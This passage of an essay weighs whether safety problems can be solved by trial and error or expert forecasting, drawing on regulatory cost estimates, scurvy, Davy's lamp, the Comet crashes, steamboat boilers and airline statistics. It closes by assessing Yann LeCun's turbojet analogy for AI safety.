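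Some safeguards have taken longer than expected. The national air quality standards that followed the US Clean Air Act of 1970 were supposed to take about a decade to meet. Almost thirty years later, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, were still unsure how, when or even whether the country would meet the original goals. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued a rule on lead and expected new production processes to help smelters comply. The only American smelter to use one of these processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still "on the horizon" in 1995. Employers relied mainly on respirators and other protective gear instead. OSHA's analysts knew which processes looked promising but did not know whether they would succeed commercially.

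Experience with a similar problem can also make experts overconfident. The French engineers who began building a canal across Panama in the 1880s badly underestimated the work because they used the Suez Canal as their model.

### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

People remember Rutherford's remark because the reactor worked. Suppose experts dismiss 100 ideas and 95 of them fail. A list of famous blunders will draw only on the other five, so every expert on it will have been wrong. The same would be true if 50 of the ideas had succeeded, so the list can show that experts' doubts are sometimes mistaken, but not how often.

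A fair sample would consist of problems chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those still unsolved at the end. It would include every expert forecast about those problems, with the exact wording, any conditions and the date by which the expert expected success or failure. The wording matters because reporters gave different versions of what Rutherford said, and whether he was right depends on which version is accurate.

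Badash and colleagues come close to this for a single problem. They collected four decades of statements from both believers and doubters, including thirteen past or future Nobel laureates. But historians study early opinion about atomic energy because atomic energy turned out to work, and an equally thorough history of an energy source that never worked would make the doubters look right.

### Predicted and actual costs of safety rules

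Regulators' cost estimates are a less dramatic but more systematic record. Before American agencies issue a major rule, they have to estimate what it will cost to comply. Each estimate is in effect a written expert forecast of how hard it will be to reduce a harm, and researchers can later compare it with the actual cost.

Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 specialists and found 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with usable cost figures from both before and after the rules took effect. They generally called an estimate accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), published a year later under the same title, extended the sample to 28 rules. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten such surveys, including one by the White House budget office in 2005 and one of British rules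 in 2006. In every survey, overestimates outnumbered underestimates.

| Survey | Rules | Too high | Too low | About right | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999, total cost | 25 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| The same rules, cost per unit | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000, total cost | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 (with unclear cases) | – |
| US budget office, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 | – |
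| British rules, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | – |

"Cost per unit" means, for example, the cost of removing a ton of pollution. For rules from OSHA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates of this cost were too low about as often as too high. The excess of overestimates in the 1999 sample came from state and foreign regulators, who overestimated the cost per unit in six cases out of seven.

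Unforeseen technical solutions explain some of the overestimates. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974, a new way of stripping the gas from plastic came into commercial use within a year, and the direct costs were 20–25% of the forecast. Analysts of the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants assumed that scrubbers would remove 80–85% of the gas, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Some solutions were much simpler. Officials had expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and lost three.

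Nobody has measured what share of the error such solutions account for, and Harrington and colleagues say their sample is too small to separate the causes. But their case summaries show that such solutions don't explain all of the error. For six of the twelve rules whose total cost regulators overestimated, they also overestimated the cut in pollution or exposure, so the rules cost less partly because they achieved less. Spending on the coke oven rule of the 1970s, for instance, fell far below the forecast mainly because many firms did not fully comply.

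Agency procedures also push the cost estimates up. An agency often has to show that firms can meet a rule with existing technology, so it estimates the cost of that technology and ignores anything better that might be developed. Companies complain loudly when an estimate is too low, but hardly anyone complains when it is too high. Like Rutherford's forecast, such an estimate describes what the task would take with the means available at the time.

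*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and examines both how firms complied and what they spent. It found that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected. Experts therefore seem to be worse at predicting how firms will comply than at predicting what compliance will cost. However, 11 of the 28 studies concern a single programme, the trading of sulphur dioxide permits, and few of them estimate a rule's total cost.

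### Criticisms of the cost studies

Simpson's main objection is statistical. Costs are probably skewed, with many moderate cases and a few very expensive ones. If nine rules cost 80 each and a tenth costs 280, the average is 100. An agency that forecasts 100 every time is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Averaging ratios can also make unbiased forecasts look too high. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the unbiased forecast is 100, but the ratio of forecast to actual cost averages 1⅓.

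Simpson tested for bias by fitting a line to the predicted and actual costs of 18 rules from four countries. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He got 0.95 and −0.09, both well within the margin of error. However, individual forecasts were often far off, with ratios of predicted to actual cost ranging from 0.2 to 11.2. Simpson concludes that the main problem with the estimates may be inaccuracy rather than bias, but he warns that the 18 rules are a convenience sample and that the analysts who worked on them may have been unusually careful.

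Selection affects these studies too. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 sample used market incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare among regulations as a whole. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of those eight, and Harrington and colleagues worried that they had picked rules especially prone to overestimation. Some specialists also remembered strong evidence that the estimates for particular rules were wrong, but the researchers found no detailed figures on actual costs for several of these rules. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) made 34 new comparisons in nine case studies and found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar one to overestimate benefits.

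Nobody can check the cost estimates for rules that regulators never issued, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence about problems that are poorly understood at first. Regulators usually act when they can already name a technology that would work. The record therefore shows how experts misjudge the cost of carrying out a known approach, and it includes almost no problems for which nobody had one.

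### Inferences from pessimism and optimism

Expert pessimism is most informative about methods that the expert has examined. Rutherford's calculation correctly ruled out accelerators as a source of power, but it did not cover a reaction that nobody had seen. Forecasters should therefore give such a judgement a lot of weight over a few years, when people will mostly be using present methods, and progressively less over several decades. A pessimistic argument that covers every possible method, for example because it rests on a law of physics, deserves much more weight over any period.

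When an approach already exists and experts object to its cost, the surveys justify at most a modest discount to the experts' estimates. Overestimates outnumber underestimates by ratios ranging from 4:3 to 6:1, but a skewed distribution of costs could explain part of that gap, and some of the savings came from doing less than planned.

Expert optimism deserves more weight when it rests on an observed effect. Szilard's idea hardly changed between 1934 and 1939, but it went from a guess to a research plan. Even optimists who are right that something can work may be wrong about when it will arrive or what it will cost, as Strauss was.

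An expert's forecast may also depend on what the expert stands to gain. Promoters of public works tend to underestimate costs to get their projects approved, while industries facing a new rule tend to overestimate the cost of complying. Harrington and colleagues ask why, if technical progress makes regulations so much cheaper than expected, it so seldom does the same for public works. The difference in incentives is one plausible answer.

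It also helps to ask a pessimist which discovery would change the forecast. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that getting atomic energy by using charged particles looked like science fiction, but that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more neutrons would make it possible. Experimenters found such a reaction five years later, and anyone who had noted his answer would have known that the earlier forecasts no longer applied.

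## Whether a solution needs a theory

People can sometimes prevent a harm before they know its cause. Lead was already protecting X-ray users before experiments settled what was burning them. Not knowing the cause is therefore weaker evidence that a solution will take a long time than people often assume.

A remedy works if using it reduces the harm. People understand a remedy if they also know which part of it reduces the harm and what would make it stop working. Sailors had a working remedy for scurvy, and the British navy lost it, during the centuries before anyone understood it.

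### A cure for scurvy without an explanation

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It swells the gums, loosens the teeth and eventually kills, but patients recover quickly when they eat fresh food. Sailors discovered this cure repeatedly. According to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*, Vasco da Gama sent a man ashore for oranges for his sick crew in 1498, and in 1617 the East India Company's surgeon-general, John Woodall, advised sending lemon juice on every ship.

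In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, compared six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy. He chose cases as similar as he could find, housed the men together and gave them the same basic diet. For two weeks, two men drank cider, two took dilute sulphuric acid, two vinegar, two sea water, and two a paste of garlic, mustard seed, radish root and myrrh. The last two each ate two oranges and a lemon a day until the fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered well enough to nurse the rest.

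Twelve patients could be enough because the effect was so large. If the treatments had made no difference, the chance that the two best recoveries would both be in the two men who ate fruit was 1 in 66. The chance that they would both be in men given the same treatment, whichever it was, was 1 in 11. That would be weak evidence by itself, but sailors had already singled out citrus fruit in their reports.

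Some historians suspect that Lind fabricated his trial. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, found that the *Salisbury*'s muster roll records almost no sickness until the ship reached Plymouth in June, though he thinks the navy may have discouraged officers from recording it. The case for citrus does not depend on whether the trial took place, because later experience confirmed that citrus works.

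Lind had his own theory of scurvy, but it helped him little. He considered scurvy a disease of faulty digestion and excretion, which foul air and lack of exercise made worse. He gave the trial four pages in a book of 450 and never clearly stated that citrus juice cures scurvy. Because fresh fruit spoils at sea, he recommended boiling the juice down to a syrup, which contains almost no vitamin C. According to an essay on the website Idle Words (2010), he never thought to test the syrup. Lind later ran the naval hospital at Haslar, where he treated hundreds of scurvy patients with lemon juice, so he could have compared the syrup with the juice without any theory.

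In 1754, the navy's medical board turned down a proposal to supply fruit juice, the James Lind Library reports. In 1780, according to Lloyd (1963), the Channel Fleet landed 2,400 men with scurvy after a six-week cruise. The Admiralty ordered lemon juice for its ships in 1795, and in 1799 it required an ounce a day on all ships on foreign service after two weeks at sea. Haslar naval hospital admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in the five years from 1806 to 1810.

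### How the navy lost its remedy

Many doctors believed that the acid in lemons cured scurvy. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, a letter to a medical journal in 1800, Trotter reported that he had cured the disease with crystals of citric acid and vouched that they were as good as fresh fruit. He was mistaken. *Scurvy*, a history of the disease, describes a 1918 experiment in which lemon juice still protected guinea pigs after researchers had removed its citric acid.

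In 1860 the Admiralty began replacing Mediterranean lemons with limes from British plantations in the West Indies. The limes were more acidic, so people who believed that acid prevented scurvy expected them to work better. Fresh lime juice had only a quarter of the strength of lemon juice in the animal tests that Idle Words cites, while the BBC's *James Lind* puts its vitamin C content at about half that of lemon juice. The navy's suppliers also left the juice in open tanks and pumped it through copper pipes, exposing it to air and copper, which both destroy vitamin C. When researchers tested naval and merchant samples on animals in 1918, many gave no protection.

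Nobody noticed for about fifteen years that the juice was useless, because it takes much longer to see that a preventive has failed than that a cure has worked. A sick man given good juice improves within days, but a healthy man given useless juice can take up to six months to fall ill, and by then a steamship had usually reached port.

In 1875, George Nares led an expedition to the Arctic. Two men in his sledging party developed scurvy within days of leaving the ship, and half the party was sick within five weeks. Some of the men who stayed aboard and drank lime juice every day also fell ill. Doctors did not know what made juice work against scurvy, so many came to doubt the whole remedy when they could have concluded that this particular juice was bad.

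Another polar expedition, which set out in 1894, added to the doubts. The men who ate fresh bear meat stayed well, while those who lived on preserved meat and lime juice all showed signs of scurvy, and two died. Fresh meat contains vitamin C, but nobody yet knew vitamins existed. Some doctors concluded that scurvy was a slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances they believed bacteria produced in tainted meat.

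*The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, describes an experiment by Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley that seemed to confirm the poison theory. Monkeys that ate meat from a freshly opened tin did not get scurvy, while those that ate meat from a tin left open for some days developed what looked like the disease. A third group ate the old meat with an apple or a banana every day and had a milder form. The article says that a few dozen experiments are too few to settle the question, but it describes the theory as well supported and suggests that cleaner ships, shorter voyages and better food helped rid the navy of scurvy.

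Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–1904 carefully applied the mistaken theory that poison in tainted food caused scurvy. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) reports that an inspector rejected 165 of the main supplier's 450 cases of tins, and the ship's doctors examined every tin before a meal. Scurvy still broke out in October 1902. It disappeared after Scott had the ship scrubbed and disinfected and put the crew on fresh seal meat. Because the cleaners had found little dirt, Edward Wilson, one of the doctors, stopped suspecting damp and went back to blaming the tinned food, so the outbreak strengthened the poison theory.

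That theory led to good advice while the men ate fresh seal in camp, but not on the march. To make the meat light enough for sledges, Scott had it boiled repeatedly, which destroyed its vitamin C. All three men on his southern journey that summer developed scurvy. His ration for the South Pole in 1911 contained no vitamin C either, and Edward Evans, who led the last party to turn back, collapsed with the disease. It is uncertain whether scurvy also weakened Scott and the four men who died with him.

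The explanation for scurvy came partly by luck. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich were studying another deficiency disease and switched from pigeons to guinea pigs, which happen to be among the few animals that need vitamin C in their food. The guinea pigs developed scurvy on a diet of grain. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) dates general acceptance of the deficiency theory to about 1920. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated the vitamin in 1928. *Vitamin C in Plants* credits him and Charles Glen King with showing in 1932 that it prevents scurvy, 185 years after Lind's trial.

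The navy could have kept its remedy for scurvy without waiting for the discovery of vitamins. Animal tests showed in 1918 that lime juice was weaker than lemon juice, fourteen years before anyone identified the vitamin. Doctors could have compared the juices even in 1860 by giving lemon to some merchant seamen and lime to others, since scurvy still occurred among them. A correct theory would have given the Admiralty a reason to test the switch from lemons to limes, but the switch seemed like an improvement under the theory that acid cured scurvy.

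### The miners' safety lamp

Coal miners worked by the light of open flames, which could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1812, an explosion at Felling Colliery killed 92 men and boys. According to History Today's *Davy’s lamp described*, the disaster spurred efforts to find a safer light. On 9 November 1815, the chemist Humphry Davy unveiled a lamp that surrounded the flame with fine metal gauze.

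A flame spreads when burning gas heats the gas beside it enough to ignite it. The gauze lets air in, but its wires cool the burning gas passing through the holes so much that it can't ignite the firedamp outside. Davy found the principle by experimenting with flames in narrow tubes, and attributed it to cooling. He knew little about the chemical reactions in a flame, but he did not need to. The cooling theory also shows when the lamp becomes dangerous. A strong draught can drive the flame through the gauze before the wires cool it, and a hole in the gauze lets the flame straight out.

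Understanding the theory was not enough to make miners or mine owners stay within those limits. Mines kept using the original design for decades. According to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*, a Royal Commission of 1879–1886 examined more than two hundred lamps and stressed how unsafe the older types were. The Pitt Rivers Museum reports that most lamps made after 1882 had a metal bonnet to protect the gauze.

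It is hard to establish whether the lamp reduced deaths. Davy's *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines* includes favourable reports from working collieries, among them one from Wales where the lamp burned off enough firedamp to clear the workings for a considerable time. But reports selected by the inventor cannot show what happened across the industry. MyLearning, a teaching resource, says the lamp encouraged miners to work deeper, gassier seams, where draughts made it less safe. This is plausible, because a mine owner could use a safer light either to protect the men or to reach more coal.

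Seams were already getting deeper, and explosions more common, in the late eighteenth century. A rise or fall in deaths after 1815 would therefore not prove whether the lamp had worked. A fair test would compare explosion deaths per miner with and without the lamp in equally gassy seams, but Britain had no mines inspectors to collect national figures until 1850. Total deaths are an even poorer guide. Most accidents came from falls of the pit wall, according to an 1866 article quoted in The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*, and a dim lamp made those more likely.

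### The Comet crashes

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. It flew about twice as high as other airliners, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 8¼ pounds per square inch, 50% higher than usual. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard.

*Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report of the public inquiry, describes what followed. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services, and a committee of engineers listed every cause they could think of. They considered fire the most likely, but modified the aircraft to address every possibility on the list. Flights resumed on 23 March with the cause still unknown. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

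Flying the modified aircraft could not quickly have shown whether the changes worked. By April 1954 Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, and before the Naples crash they had suffered one unexplained break-up. (The inquiry accepted that a storm had destroyed another Comet in 1953.) At a steady rate of one break-up per 25,000 hours, a fleet with no effective repair would have a 5% chance of flying 75,000 hours without one. Reasonable confidence in the changes would have taken three times as much flying as all Comets had done so far.

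After the second crash, the government asked Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, to investigate. On 18 April he decided to test a whole cabin for metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. His staff put a Comet's cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped in more water to pressurize the cabin as in flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, whereas a cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

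The tests began in early June. In each simulated flight, the engineers pressurised the cabin once and bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every thousand flights, they raised the pressure a third above normal. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated in the tank, for a total of 3,060, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Algae from the water had stained part of the crack, so the crack had existed for several cycles before it spread.

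Gauges then indicated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the window, two thirds of what the metal could bear. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over two or three inches.

Meanwhile, the navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television and had raised about 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. Investigators dropped breakable wooden models from a balloon to study how the pieces had fallen. In a wider search, an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof that had signs of fatigue beside a window corner. The inquiry reported on 1 February 1955, less than ten months after the Naples crash.

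One expert witness doubted that fatigue could explain both accidents, because the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. The investigators answered that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of at least nine, while the lives of these three aircraft differed by a factor of little more than three. They had also ruled out every other proposed cause. The evidence was weaker for Naples because they had little of the wreckage.

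De Havilland had tested for fatigue too. In 1953 its engineers pressurised a section of cabin 16,000 times before it cracked, well beyond the planned life of 10,000 flights. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes this misleading result to an earlier test, in which the engineers had loaded the same section to as much as twice its working pressure. That load made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft in service, which had never been loaded this way. In 1956 British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

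Besides money, wreckage and spare aircraft, Hall's team had a great advantage over the doctors who studied scurvy, who had no concept of a vitamin. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue and had been testing wings for it, so the investigators were looking for where a known process had occurred. Still, finding the cause did not make the aircraft safe at once. Comets returned to airline service only after four years, with a new model.

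### When trial is enough

Trial without theory works best when the effect is quick and easy to see. Lind's scurvy trial took less than a fortnight to show a result, but the same method could not have protected early X-ray users from cancers that appeared many years after exposure. It also works poorly for rare disasters, because a long period without one may be luck.

Without a theory, a solution also depends on conditions staying close to those of the trial. Lemon juice kept working as long as the navy bought the same fruit and prepared it the same way. De Havilland's test cabin differed from the aircraft in service in a way the company's engineers did not realise was important. Even an incomplete theory can help by showing which differences matter. Davy's account of cooling was enough to identify draughts as a danger.

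A wrong theory can be worse than none if it persuades people that a harmful change to a remedy is safe. People can guard against this by retesting the remedy whenever its ingredients or surroundings change, provided the test is quick and any harm from a failure is tolerable.

Designers can also allow for what they do not know. De Havilland tried to give the Comet's cabin a known safe life, so a mistake about that life was fatal. Boeing and other manufacturers gave their early jets extra structure to carry the load if one part failed, and features to stop cracks from spreading. Their engineers had to know that cracks would occur but did not have to predict where each one would start.

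## Learning from repeated accidents

Investigators found the weakness in the Comet airliner after two crashes. Steamboats, and airliners as a whole, became safe much more slowly, over hundreds of accidents.

Both industries followed the same cycle. When a machine fails, someone investigates, and its makers or the government change a design or a rule. Failures become rarer, and investigating the remaining ones reveals the next cause. People don't need a clear approach at the start, because each accident gives them a specific problem to fix.

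Repeated accidents make a technology safer only if the failures are visible, traceable to a cause and frequent enough to learn from. Society also has to survive them and keep building. Later machines have to resemble the ones that failed, or the lessons won't apply.

Learning from accidents slows as it succeeds, because there are fewer accidents to learn from. Suppose each accident leads to a change that cuts the accident rate by 10%, so that about seven accidents halve it. With steady traffic and ten accidents a year at first, the first halving takes about a year, the next takes two and the one after that four. Growing traffic speeds this up but causes more accidents, which can be avoided by studying near misses instead.

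### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on 9 June 1816, less than a decade after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel in Philadelphia investigated the problem in 1817 but could not work out why boilers exploded. It still recommended testing them as gunsmiths tested barrels and fitting two safety valves, one locked against tampering, but the state legislature ignored the advice.

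Boiler explosions were frequent and visible, but their causes were hard to trace. The blast often destroyed the evidence (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*), and witnesses contradicted one another. Some engineers believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others believed that fresh water turned instantly into high-pressure steam when it entered an overheated boiler.

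In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis, killing perhaps 60 people. The Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and applied science, which had estimated the cost at about $1,500. A team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, both with gauges for temperature and water level. The team found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. It also disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. In an abandoned quarry, the team blew up test boilers by raising the pressure gradually, which disproved western steamboat men's belief that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion. A second team measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

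The institute reported on boiler explosions in 1836, after spending about six years finding out what did and didn't burst boilers. Only 500 separate copies of the report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. It took another thirteen years to get the findings to the people who ran the boilers, when the Commissioner of Patents issued long extracts in an edition of 10,000 in 1849.

Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the law as rather toothless. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria, and their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly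 because many owners could not pay damages.

A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service at public expense. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. They also licensed engineers and pilots. The law required a locked safety valve as well. The Philadelphia panel had recommended much the same valve and pressure test 35 years earlier.

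### Explosions per mile travelled

Historians had usually counted explosions and deaths without allowing for traffic. Langlois and colleagues combined corrected accident lists for the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. Grouping their yearly figures gives this record:

| Years | Explosions a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
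|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | about 5 | about 50 | about 370 |
| 1831–1838 | 8 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1845 | 9 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–1852 | 13 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–1860 | 6 | 2 | 28 |

The first row is approximate because the traffic estimate for 1830 repeats the one for 1828, which looks like a slip.

Between 1825 and 1852, the risk of a steamboat boiler explosion per mile traveled fell by about five sixths, but traffic grew about fortyfold, so newspaper readers saw more and more disasters. Langlois and colleagues conclude that Congress did not rescue a system that was out of control. Around 1850, boiler explosions killed about as many people per person-mile as American car accidents killed per vehicle-mile in the mid-1940s. This comparison leaves out steamboat fires and collisions with submerged trees.

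The claim that safety was improving steadily holds better for explosions than for deaths. Deaths per mile rose by about 30% between 1839–1845 and 1846–1852, because the average explosion killed twelve people, up from seven. Boats had become larger and more crowded, which probably explains some of the increase. It is therefore unclear whether passengers were safer in the years just before the second law than in the early 1840s.

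The economists ran a regression to separate the effect of the laws from the trend, controlling for time, the age of the fleet and crowding. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile were about 65% lower than the model would have predicted without it. The effect disappeared when they changed the law's date to 1848 or 1850 in the model.

If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 instead of 47. The gap narrowed from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, which suggests that the law partly sped up improvements that were already on the way. The estimate is rough because other things changed at about the same time.

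One of those changes was the doctor pump, which could keep feeding water to the boilers while the boat stood still. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because earlier pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. The fires kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. The doctor pump came into wide use shortly before 1852. Rivermen found this remedy knowing that low water led to explosions but not why.

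The economists also suggest that owners supervised crews more closely as ownership became more concentrated. That can't explain the early progress, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24% in 1830 to 32% in 1840 before falling.

Safety improved slowly even with so many failures to learn from. About 180 explosions occurred between the late 1820s and the late 1840s, while the rate fell by five-sixths. That is a fall of about 1% per explosion, or a halving every 70 explosions. This may overstate how much was learned from each explosion, because better iron and more accurate machining would have prevented some explosions anyway.

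### A safety device that failed

The Treasury also promoted a device based on the Franklin Institute's research. French law required steamboat boilers to have a piece of alloy that melted at a set temperature and gave a warning. The institute found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. Bache proposed sealing the alloy in a tube, and the inventor Cadwallader Evans used this principle in a safety guard that he perfected in 1850. One steamboat captain said he was willing to stand over any boilers that had one.

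By 1855, Bernhardt reports, the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of boats. It apparently worked poorly. By 1853, a government inspector who had recommended it was concerned that the alloy performed well in the laboratory but not on the river. Boat engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", resented Evans's patent and the loss of control over their machinery, and reportedly tied the devices down. Some boats with guards exploded. By the early 1860s, the inspectors had replaced the guards with plain tin plugs.

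The guard can't have contributed much to the improvement after 1852, because explosions fell from 16 that year to five in 1853, before most boats had a guard. Langlois and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the yearly pressure test. The test was harder to evade, since an engineer could tie down a guard during a voyage but could not undo a failed test.

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), uses steam boilers as a warning about software. By her account, attempts to add safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and accident rates fell rapidly only after they did, well after the middle of the nineteenth century. The Evans guard fits this account, but the doctor pump and the long fall in explosions before 1852 do not, because people made boilers much safer while still understanding them poorly.

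Leveson's comparison is stronger on speed. She writes that in the early twentieth century, a basic technical discovery took about 30 years to become a commercial product. By 2004 it took two or three, and the product might be obsolete in five. Engineers therefore have less time to learn from one design before the next replaces it. Some old precautions also work badly in software. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem in flight came from the part that managed the backup. Because a single accident can now do more damage, Leveson wants engineers to put more effort into preventing the first one.

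### Airliners

Aviation has the best long record of this kind of learning. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk of dying each time a passenger boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their series:

| Period | One death per | Times safer than the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | – |
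| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 |

The risk of flying fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every decade, so flying in 2018–2022 was about 39 times safer than in 1968–1977. The figures cover accidents and deliberate attacks but not Covid-19 infections caught on board. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and safety agencies' work all contributed, but the study mainly measured the trend and did not separate their effects.

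Risk varied widely around the world average. In the two safer groups of countries, it was about one death per 80 million boardings in 2018–2022. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group, although it was also falling there by about a factor of two. Airlines in those countries could in principle have copied what airlines in the safer countries had already learned, so knowledge alone was evidently not enough to make flying safe.

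The safer groups had only seven fatal accidents in those five years, which left investigators few crashes to learn from. Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the industry also researched its close calls, at considerable cost, and accepted findings of fault that most organisations would resist.

He mainly argues that tests and calculations cannot establish how safe an airliner is. American regulators require each safety-critical element to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to fly a billion hours. Each time engineers make an element ten times as reliable, they must also foresee conditions ten times as rare, and they become more likely to miss one.

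Engineers use arithmetic to fill gaps in their evidence about reliability, as Downer (2009) shows in *When Failure is an Option*. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and a second part can take over its work, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But this holds only if nothing can disable both parts together. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines and landed safely. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, a failure that engineers had considered impossible.

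Confidence in a new airliner rests mainly on the service records of similar ones. *Airplane Design for Reliability* (1963) describes how engineers estimated departure delays for the Boeing 727. They sorted the delays in 82,187 departures of the earlier 707 and 720 by component, compared each component with its counterpart in the 727, and predicted that the new aircraft would have 43% as many delays. Delays are easier to predict this way than crashes because they are far more common, but designers also study the rarer failures. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) lists incidents and accidents among the shortcomings of earlier models that designers examine before starting a new one.

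Learning from accidents works only if new aircraft resemble old ones. Downer argues that manufacturers delayed or gave up promising materials and layouts for this reason. His argument is historical, and he does not measure how much of the gain in safety came from keeping designs stable, but it explains how an industry could reach a level of safety that no test could have demonstrated. Western steamboat builders had also settled on one type of engine by the end of the 1830s, so a better pump or gauge for one boat would suit most others.

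The gains are not permanent. In early 2024 a section of fuselage blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out bolts. Nobody died, but Downer found the accident alarming because it was so ordinary and the industry had learned long before to check its bolts.

### LeCun's turbojet argument

LeCun's comparison of AI with the turbojet assumes that developers can learn in the same way. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares the fear of a sudden takeover to a 1960 plan to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hope for the best. He says nobody would do that, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* records that he has also likened present worries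 about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojets in 1920, before anyone had built one.

Early steamboat engineers could not have described a safe boiler, but their successors built one. The history supports him on that one important point. It also supports the note that TIME's editors added to his answer, that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe.

LeCun's own forecast for AI weakens the analogy. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he says that superintelligence will require a few conceptual breakthroughs and that scaling up present systems will not be enough. If he is right, people have more time, but superintelligent systems would be a new design, and the service record of today's language models would provide little evidence about them. He proposes building in objectives that the system cannot violate, but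 these would also start without a service record.

### One try or many

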